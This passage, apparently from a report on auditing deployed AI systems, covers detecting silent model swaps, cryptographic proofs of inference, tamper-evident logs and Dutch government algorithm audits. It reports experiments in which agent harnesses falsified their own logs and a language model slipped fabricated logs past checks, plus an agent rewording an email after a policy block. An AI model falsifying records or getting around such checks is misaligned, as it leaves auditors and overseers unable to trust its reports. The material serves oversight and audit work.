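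Ferrario's test can also count two systems as the same when they are built from different models. That may be sensible for regulators, but it is too loose for some audit evidence. Two models might each flag 96% of urgent letters, but one might miss mostly scans and the other mostly letters about children. An auditor could not use a list of the first model's weaknesses to choose which of the second model's decisions to check.

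Suppose the assistant relies on a rented language model, and on 10 August the company that runs it installs a new model under the old name without telling the triage supplier. The triage supplier could have planned for updates, for instance by promising to accept a new model only if it flags at least 95% of a fixed set of urgent letters. An unannounced update bypasses that check, so the supplier can't claim that it assessed the change in advance. Because the intended purpose is the same, the update is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, and nobody knows that until someone repeats the tests. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, is stricter than the article because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. A cautious supplier would treat the update as substantial until the tests show otherwise.

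Even if the law treats the assistant as the same system, the auditor should split the quarter's records at 10 August. The assistant flagged 388 of the quarter's 400 urgent referrals, but that could combine 173 of 174 before the update (99.4%) with 215 of 226 after it (95.1%). The quarter's average would then be a poor guide to the next quarter. If "version 3.2" in the hospital's claim includes the underlying model, the records from 10 August onward are about a different version.

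The effect of a new system prompt depends on what the prompt changes. If an engineer tells the model to answer in one word, the purpose and the profile stay the same, but the model may do worse without room to reason, so the supplier has to repeat the accuracy test. If the new prompt tells the assistant to flag patients who would suit the hospital's new heart clinic, the assistant is no longer sorting letters by urgency. That is a change of purpose under both the Act and Ferrario's first criterion, even if the assistant scores well on accuracy.

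### Detecting a different model from its answers

An auditor who can't inspect the computer that runs the model can still study what it writes. Gao and colleagues treat this as a statistical comparison of two sets of text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. The distance between the two sources is

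average match between two trusted replies + average match between two replies from the service − 2 × average match between one reply of each kind.

If two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match at 12, and a reply from the trusted copy matches one from the service at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources were the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To measure how large a distance chance alone can produce, the auditor repeats the calculation with both sets of replies drawn from the trusted copy.

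In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. After light retraining, with one pass over 1,000 extra examples, it detected the change more than half the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 16-bit or full precision as faithful, but 11 of the 31 services still failed. One service's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

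A failure shows that the outputs differ, but not why or whether they are worse. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no company saw the results before publication.

The test works much less well when a service sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mixed answers from an original model with answers from a substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag the original model alone. Running the same model on different software could also produce false results.

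Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this kind of partial substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising it would find each reply, compared with what it would typically write:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An honest company may use a different temperature or add a default prompt, which shifts the scores of all the replies together. So the method first finds the temperature that best centers the scores, then counts the replies that still score above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

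The researchers sent 200 requests to each of 26 services they had classified as honest, and the method's false alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. They then simulated services that passed 10% of requests to a substitute. The method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The test by Gao and colleagues never reached that rate in the settings where the researchers compared the two. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU).

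The method could miss a silent update. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer, the method detected it at most 7% of the time in long replies, even if a quarter of the replies came from it. The method could also flag a system when only the prompt is new. One company that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although it may have been running the right model.

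In fingerprinting, the auditor instead tries to identify the model by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of many known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed, and three more were unusually far from the official model. Two offerings sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On systems whose identity the researchers knew, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models and missed 5% of substitutes. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

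In their tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers' versions had the right fingerprint, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions averaged about 37%, compared with 83.8% from Google directly. Either the fingerprinting misidentified the model or something other than the model had changed. In both cases, an auditor who checked only the fingerprint would have accepted a service that got most of the questions wrong.

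These methods have practical limits for the triage assistant. If it returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", there is little text to compare, so the auditor would want the model's full written answers. The method of Mei and colleagues also requires the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. To avoid needing the weights, Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the service's replies with its own earlier ones, which reveals a change but not whether the earlier model was the documented one. Finally, a test in October provides little evidence about which model was in use in August. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their checks does not establish that later requests get the same model, and the same is true of earlier requests.

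### Committing to a model with a hash

Stronger evidence needs the supplier's cooperation. The simplest kind is a hash commitment:

1. Before the test, the supplier calculates the hash of the file of weights and gives it to the auditor or publishes it.
2. Whoever runs the test confirms that the tested file has this hash and puts the hash in the report.
3. Later, someone the auditor trusts calculates the hash of the file on the computer that serves the hospital.

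Constructing a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so a match shows that the two files are identical. Hashing takes very little computation, but it doesn't show which model produces the answers, because a computer can store one model and run another. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways to show this.

### Hardware that signs what ran

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into or alter while it runs. The chip encrypts its memory and can sign an attestation of which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test to later use:

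1. The enclave starts from published software. The chip measures that software, much as a hash does, and signs the result with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The supplier and the auditor check the signature. The supplier then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and test data, so neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave calculates the hashes of the model, program and data, runs the test, and issues a signed statement that ties the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
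4. When the system is in use, an enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the test score, the prompt and the answer.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These have no GPU and little memory, so the researchers had to quantize the model to four bits. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, since running on the same processor without an enclave still cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

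The protocol also lets an enclave certify that a quantized model came from a particular original, so a company can test the small copy and sell access to the large one. Auditors should be wary of this, because the certificate proves only where the copy came from, not that it behaves like the original. In the prototype, the four-bit copy answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model, which also had more room for text.

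Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is also the company that rents out the computers. Researchers have found several attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on different makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. Repeating the test makes a false score less likely, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model.

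An attestation also covers only what is inside the enclave. If the triage supplier put the model there but left the scanning software and the threshold on an ordinary server, someone could change either without affecting the signature.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. It lets a company prove that a particular model gave a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a private model had reached a stated test score. The same technique can cover individual answers in use:

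1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash.
2. It rewrites the model to use only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run.
3. For each answer, it records the intermediate values of the calculation. These must satisfy a huge set of equations, which hold only if every step was correct.
4. It commits to these values before it learns which random points the verifier's check will use.
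5. It adds random numbers that hide the weights and sends a proof, which anyone can check against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Random checks work because the equations are encoded as polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the check picks a point at random from *N* possibilities, a false calculation has at most a *d*/*N* chance of passing. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, that chance is less than one in 10³¹.

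The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the time to prove an answer from GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, from 3,601 seconds to 599. An older system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for smaller models that proves a longer text in one go.

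| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 8 billion weights, 4-bit | 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32.8 billion or fewer |
| Cost | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU | 71–93 times the time a normal service takes to read the prompt | 41–50 times the time to compute the same tokens |
| Size of the evidence | A signed statement | About 18.8 MB per request | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
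| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the auditor has to trust | The hardware maker and the enclave software | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software |

The two multiples have different baselines, so they don't show which system is cheaper. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, which costs 6.4 cents. If the hospital received 10,000 letters of that length, proving them all would cost $640 and take one GPU 11 days. That is affordable, but Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

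Proofs also differ in how much they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most probable next one. It doesn't check random sampling, and it still verifies if a company cuts an answer short. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, as well as the random choices and the stopping point.

Song's main objection to both designs is that their proofs cover the whole-number version of the model, while companies serve the ordinary version. This brings back the auditor's original problem of testing one system while another is in use. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, he reports disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. A supplier wanting proofs for the triage assistant would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to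 the hospital and repeat the accuracy test on it.

Song proposes to leave the ordinary model in place and check randomly chosen pieces of its calculation, allowing for rounding. With 105 checks, a company that skipped half the work would have almost no chance of passing, but one that skipped 2% would pass about 12% of the time. By default, Song guarantees detection only when at least half of the work or half of the tokens are wrong. That would catch a company that sends a request to a cheaper model, but not one that tampers with a few words. In a triage answer, one word can decide whether a patient is flagged.

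An auditor doesn't need a proof for every letter. If the auditor chose 299 letters at random after the quarter ended and the supplier produced a valid proof for each recorded answer, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the recorded answers differ from what the committed model would have given. This is slightly weaker than showing that the model ran in August because, as Song notes, a proof shows that the supplier has a valid calculation leading to the answer, which it could have done later. Two models will often agree on a one-word answer, so the supplier should commit to the model's full text when the model produces it.

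Even if the supplier could do all this perfectly, the proof would not show that the system's answers were right. For a stroke patient whose letter the assistant wrongly left unflagged, it would show only that the documented model, with the documented prompt, answered "not urgent". An enclave would also validly sign a score of 96% on a test that counted hospital admissions instead of urgent cases. Scanned letters that the software couldn't open would have no proof at all, because they never reached the model.

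## Operating logs as evidence of what the system did

Once the auditor knows which version handled the letters, they need to find out what it did with them. The evidence is in operating logs, the records that a system and the components around it write while they run. A settings file can't replace these logs, because it shows only what the triage assistant could do and what the hospital intended. The settings might include a threshold of 0.70 and a step that sends every unflagged letter to a nurse, but they wouldn't show which letters arrived in August, what score each one received, or whether a nurse opened them.

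### What a log entry has to contain

Many organizations save each prompt and answer. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls this record a transcript, which falls short of an audit trail. In its example, someone asks a company's internal assistant about executive pay and gets an accurate answer based on data they had no right to see. The transcript would look normal, so to find the failure an auditor would also need to know who asked, which data the assistant retrieved, which access rules were in force and whether the system applied them, and which model, configuration and data were active then.

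Agents need fuller logs because one instruction can lead to many actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. A policy check blocks its first attempt, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the lookup and the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. A log entry for a database query is also of little use unless it includes the query and the data returned.

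*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with its reasoning and the plans it rejected. (An auditor can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but it is only the model's own account.) The lists of required fields in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) add the person who authorized the action and the classification of the data. For the triage assistant, these recommendations come to roughly the following:

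| Field | Example | What the auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and times | Referral number; times of arrival and flag | Which entries in other logs concern the same letter; whether the flag came within an hour |
| Requester | The practice that sent the letter | Who started the process |
| Input | The text the model received after scanning | Whether the software could read the letter |
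| Data retrieved | Guideline passages and their versions | What the model had in front of it |
| Version | Hash of the supplier's file of identifiers | Whether version 3.2 handled the letter |
| Controls | Threshold in force; nurse's name and time of review | Whether the safeguards ran |
| Output and effect | The flag; its arrival in the specialist's queue | Whether the flag reached anyone |
| Failures and retries | Unreadable scan, second attempt | Whether the final result was the first one |

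Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the policy. For example, if the assistant's log doesn't record the times of the flags, nobody can tell from it whether they came within an hour, even with ten thousand entries.

Missing entries are ambiguous. If the log has no entry for a nurse's review, either the nurse didn't read the letter or the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each step may resolve this, but they regard it as an open problem. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites guidance that the record should be created when the event happens, because a summary compiled at the end of the work may leave out the steps that failed.

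### One claim and five sets of records

Zhao uses an invented firm to show how the verdict on one claim changes with the records. The firm's agent is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarize it and email documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

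Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and can approve several documents for one recipient at once. There are three logs. The agent writes its own, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass, logs deliveries. The verdict depends on what they contain:

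1. **Configuration only: undecidable.** The list of tools lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The agent could therefore have written to anyone, although its task involved a single outside lawyer. A configuration contains no emails, so it can't settle a claim about March.
2. **Three matching records: this email meets the policy.** The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log names that grant, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash agree in all three. The claim about March still needs a match for every other delivery.
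3. **A confirmation without a grant: contradicted.** For an email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log is complete for the period and holds no grant for it. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month. The user may well have intended to send it, but P-7 requires a grant.
4. **A lost log: undecidable.** The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed. The auditor reports the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping.
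5. **A signed log with one email missing: undecidable.** The agent's log passes every check of its signatures, but it lists three emails and the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or someone else may have sent the email from the agent's account. The server has no matching grant, but the auditor can't count the email against the agent without knowing who sent it.

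The auditor finds no grant in the third or fourth case, but the server's log is complete only in the third. Before reporting a violation based on a missing approval, an auditor must therefore establish that the log would have recorded an approval if one had been given.

### Why a claim is harder to support than to contradict

Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that relies only on it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. A sound rule, one that never gives a false verdict, can therefore only return "undecidable".

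Zhao proves this for any two histories that leave the same records when the claim holds in only one of them. More sophisticated analysis of the log can't show which history occurred, because the log is the same in both. The gateway's log can, because it would list two emails in the first history and three in the second.

The same argument leads to three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support a claim about an agent:

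- **Coverage by an independent record.** If the agent could have broken the policy without changing any record outside its control, every history in which the claim holds has a twin in which it fails. The independent record has to be one that would reveal any such action. Auditors should compare it with the agent's log in both directions, to find actions the agent left out and entries for actions that may never have happened.
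- **Approval bound to the action's details.** If the independent records say only "approved", they also fit a history in which the person approved a different attachment or recipient. A draft by an individual contributor to the IETF, which develops internet standards, addresses this by tying a signed record of the exact request a system authorized to a hash of the request the agent then sent. If the two don't match, something changed after the approval. No such record can show what the approver understood.
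- **Completeness checked apart from integrity.** When the agent leaves an email out of its log, the signatures on the other entries remain valid. An auditor who has verified the signatures has therefore learned nothing about omissions.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records establish that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of grants has none for that email, the claim is false no matter what other records are missing. Suppose the gateway delivered 240 of the agent's emails in March. One email without a grant would contradict the claim, but to support it, the auditor would have to match all 240 to grants and establish that no email bypassed the gateway.

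These proofs rest on strong assumptions. They assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. They also assume that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner, and that the audited party may omit actions from its own log but never invents one.

If the second writer is unreliable, either verdict can be wrong. A gateway that omits some deliveries from its log may hide an email that had no grant, so the auditor could support a false claim. An authorization server that omits some grants makes approved emails look unapproved, so the auditor could contradict a true one. In Zhao's case, the gateway and the server belong to other teams in the same firm, and a manager with power over all three teams could make the comparison unreliable, so a record that another organization keeps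 would be safer.

The third case depends on the assumption that the agent's software cannot write entries for things it hasn't done. The gateway shows that the email to the press address left from the agent's account, but other people can use that account. Only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. Without the assumption, the auditor would need other evidence of who sent the email.

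### What an intact log can leave out

Suppliers often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what a system did. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the entry and *H* is the hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and the hashes of all later entries no longer fit. Whoever controls the log could recalculate them, so the chain gives much better protection if an outsider holds a checkpoint, a copy of a recent hash that the owner can't change.

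Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of logs in four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log can reach the top level and still be incomplete. If the newest entries disappear, the shorter chain still verifies. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that stores checkpoints on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes that separate observers number every event on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only on channels that have an observer.

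In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outside record adds to a system's own log. They studied coding agents, where a program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain over its log and made it falsify the log as it worked. In 14 runs it left something out, and in 14 it added something that never happened. A separate process that the harness didn't control also recorded the traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed.

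The harness's hash chain flagged none of the 28 false logs, while a comparison with the outside log flagged all 28 and raised no alarms on 28 accurate logs. The chain worked as designed, since it detects only changes made after the harness writes an entry, and nobody made any. The comparison was tested on one harness and 14 short tasks, with one type of omission and one type of addition. Even if the 28 runs were independent, flagging all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%.

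Dai and colleagues ran a broader test that came closer to an auditor's situation. They fixed their comparison rules before the logs existed, then checked logs from five harnesses one at a time. They detected 116 of 122 alterations and did not wrongly flag any of the 140 unaltered logs for invented content. However, a language model with access to the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

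The outside log also exposed unplanned omissions. In 28 ordinary runs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs, with no sign of a gap. The harness had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, for instance because the model sent several at once, and had logged neither the calls nor the rejections.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. One language model identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

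Auditors also have to trust whoever runs the outside log, because that person could rewrite it. The model's provider may have its own copy of the messages, which auditors can check against the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the outside log exactly. But these copies cover only the messages, so if a harness gives the model the same false test result that it writes in its own log, the messages will contain it too. The researchers created 11 such cases, and the record of which programs had failed revealed all of them. The outside log should therefore record the agent's effects as well as its conversation with the model.

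An auditor is unlikely to find such a log already in place. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They tested the comparison only on tasks of up to seven minutes, so it is unknown how well it works over weeks of use.

### Entries that disappear in a crash

A log can also lose events even when everyone is honest. Software usually holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If a system approves a refund, reports success and then crashes before the write finishes, the customer has the money but the log has no record of the approval. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a system that responds before any durable write can't guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash.

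A system runs much slower if it waits for each record to reach the disk. Beshane's prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting and about 242 when it waited. The prototype attaches a signed receipt to every decision, with a field showing whether the record had reached storage. An auditor can use that field to tell which decisions had safely stored records and which had records that a crash could have erased.

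Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and saves each decision before returning it. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the system's components in 13 ways, running each test five times, and added five runs without a fault. Across these 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision the client received was in the log.

Shaw then crashed the database under a setting that confirms a save before the data reach the disk. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, at least one in each, and every hash chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest. Shaw could find the losses only because the client had kept its own list of the decisions it received. An auditor should ask which setting the database used and whether anyone outside the logging system has a list of decisions to compare with the log.

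The opposite error was more common. With the safer setting, the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client's normal two-second wait. Under strict settings the agent would not have acted in either case, so an "allow" entry doesn't prove that the action took place. In a separate trial, 65 calls appeared twice, once as a decision and once as an action with no decision, so adding up the entries would have counted them twice. To establish that an action took place, an auditor needs a record of its effect, such as a mail gateway's delivery record.

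The slower setting would barely slow a hospital's work. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could record about 58 decisions a second with acceptable delays. At that rate, logging a quarter's 10,000 letters would take less than three minutes. Shaw built both the system and the checker and did not test a power failure, so the finding of no losses still needs independent confirmation.

### Sources that change after the answer

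Even a complete log may refer to material that no longer exists. Suppose the assistant retrieved the hospital's guideline on chest pain before leaving a letter unflagged on 12 August, and in October the hospital replaced that guideline with a new one under the same name. The August entry would be intact, but an auditor who followed it would find the new guideline instead of the one the assistant used.

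Ozturk and Aydiner call the missing property "evidence recoverability", meaning that a reviewer can still reconstruct the evidence behind an answer after the model, the documents, the search index or the policy has changed. This requires a log that records each document's version and hash, and an archive that keeps the old text. The archive is necessary because a hash can confirm that a copy is the right one but can't be used to recover the text.

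A list of retrieved documents may also overstate what the model received. In an internal test by Ozturk and Aydiner, the software that prepared the model's input dropped the passage containing the answer in 118 of 221 selected cases. After a repair, the software kept the passage in all 221. An auditor who saw only which documents the software had retrieved would have missed the problem, so the log needs to include the text the model received.

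Even if the passage reached the model, the answer may not depend on it, because a model can answer from its training and attach a citation afterward. Testing this requires changing the source and checking whether the answer changes. Ozturk and Aydiner did this in five cases, and the answer followed the altered source each time, but they did not complete the planned test and treat the result as partial.

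Restoring the original letter and guideline lets a doctor judge whether "not urgent" was a reasonable response to the information the assistant had. This is different from rerunning the model, which may give another answer even with the same settings. Ozturk and Aydiner propose measuring how often reviewers can restore the evidence, both immediately and after an update, but have not yet run that evaluation. The hospital could do a simple version by picking 50 log entries, retrieving everything they refer to, and trying again after the next update. It should keep the old copies until the second attempt succeeds.

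### What fuller logs cost in privacy

Referral letters contain highly sensitive information, and each log that includes them is another place from which it can leak. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organizations to collect no more personal data than they need. They list possible remedies, including redaction and restricted access, but have not established which preserve enough detail for an audit.

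Beshane's system stores hashes instead of prompts. Someone who has the original prompt can check that it matches the hash. But hashes do not hide values that are easy to guess. If a log contained a plain hash of a patient's date of birth, anyone could hash the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and look for the match.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its entries by default and allows individual events to be disclosed. An auditor could then read the 50 disputed letters without access to the other 9,950. The hospital would have to keep the decryption keys safe for as long as it might need the evidence.

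The second writer can often record very little. Zhao advises that it keep only the fields the decision rule needs and limit access and retention. To reveal letters missing from the assistant's log, the regional referral service needs to record each letter's referral number and arrival time, but no medical details. The specialists who judge urgency need the full letters, but these are already in the patients' records, so the log can refer to them by number and hash.

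Deleting logs early protects patients' privacy but can make a claim impossible to check. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers and deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months, as Shaw notes. If the hospital deleted each entry after six months, an auditor who arrived in April 2027 would find no entries from July to September 2026. The hospital should decide how long its claim can be challenged and keep the few fields needed to check it for that long.

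## Outside audits and investigations of systems in use

The hospital's auditor works with the hospital's consent, from records the hospital agreed to keep. Inspectors, public auditors and consumer protection authorities have examined other systems without being invited. Some found that claims about the systems were false, but more often they found that nobody had the evidence to tell whether the claims were true.

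### A published formula and the code that ran

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. Its staff use OXREC, a tool from Oxford University that uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years and put them in a low, medium or high risk category. The service used the tool in some 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

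The service chose OXREC partly because researchers had published the formula and validated it on Dutch offenders. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate checked whether the service's software followed that formula. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* lists three defects in the code:

- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people outside prison, and the other way round. Scores came out too high for people outside prison and too low for prisoners.
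- It treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they were not in prison. Because of the swap, this group got the right formula after all.
- It used 0.512 as the weight for drug problems when predicting general reoffending, where the published formula has 0.571. This made the scores of people with drug problems too low.

The inspectors used the program code, design documents and version history to establish that all three defects dated from 2018, when the service began using the tool. So for about seven years, the validation study was evidence about a formula the service was not running.

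To estimate the effect, the inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of inputs and calculated each score with and without the errors, including errors in how the service applied the tool. For general reoffending, 75% of the scores were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Scores that were too high were off by an average of 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. In about 21% of cases, the correct formula would have given a different risk category, usually a higher one. That would be about 9,200 cases a year if each combination is as common among real suspects and prisoners as it was in the simulation.

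The 21% measures how often the software departed from the intended tool, not how often its predictions were wrong, and even the correct formula would misjudge some people. DutchNews nevertheless reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", and the inspectorate's news release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), refers to "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. The inspectors did not examine how much the scores had influenced the service's advice or the judges who read it.

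The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025. The service had stopped using the tool by the time the findings became public in February 2026. The service's director told Dutch television that she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

OXREC is a fixed formula, so anyone with the published version and one person's 13 answers could have made this comparison by recalculating the score.

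The inspectors found no coding errors in three other tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sex offenses. Researchers had validated one of them, STATIC-99R, on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002. Nobody had validated the other two, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on a Dutch population, so it is unclear how well they work there. The inspectorate therefore concluded that the service did not use OXREC responsibly, but only that its use of the other three was not *demonstrably* responsible.

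### Auditing the controls around an algorithm

Auditors can also examine how an organization supervises an algorithm without recalculating anything. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) judged nine algorithms against a list of basic requirements that the court had developed a year earlier. Six failed at least one requirement, and three met them all: one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, and one that alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. The court chose algorithms that affect many people and that it thought most likely to cause problems, so the results don't show how common such failures are across the government.

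The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), explains the method. The auditors asked each organization how it limited each risk on the list and what documents it had to show this. They rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk. At least two people made the first assessment. The organization could respond and send more documents before the auditors decided the final rating.

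This method produces evidence about controls. For example, the agency that collects traffic fines had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on service quality, and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. These controls give good reason to expect that fines reach the right people, but an auditor would have to trace a sample of fines to find out how many do.

Several of the court's findings concern checks that nobody had made. The agency responsible for identity data used software from an outside supplier to judge the quality of passport photos. Its contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm, and the agency could not check whether the software still worked as intended. Neither the agency nor the court could tell whether the software rejected photos of some groups more often than others.

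Similarly, the police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. A minister's answer to parliamentary questions, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022), says the court found the checks insufficient. The court had not established that the system was biased, although a newspaper reader could easily take the finding that way. The police also could not use the finding as evidence that the system was fair.

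The court also found that organizations often did not compare an algorithm's inputs with its outputs, and instead took the absence of error messages as proof that it worked. The hospital would make the same mistake if it assumed from a lack of error messages that its assistant had processed every scanned letter.

After the audit, the responsible state secretary asked the ministries' own technology and privacy officers whether the government could keep using the six algorithms while the organizations fixed the problems. Their assessments convinced her that it could. Some of the organizations rejected the court's conclusions in whole or in part, and the court called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying.

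### Systems that nobody declared

An audit of selected systems misses any that the auditor doesn't know about. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems that the central government was using or had tested, and about half had not had a proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% were in the public register of algorithms, according to the court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), so an auditor who started from the register would have found about 22. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes and had no direct effect on the public, so the missing entries were not all equally serious.

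Enforcement of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, relies on disclosure. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the department enforced it between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

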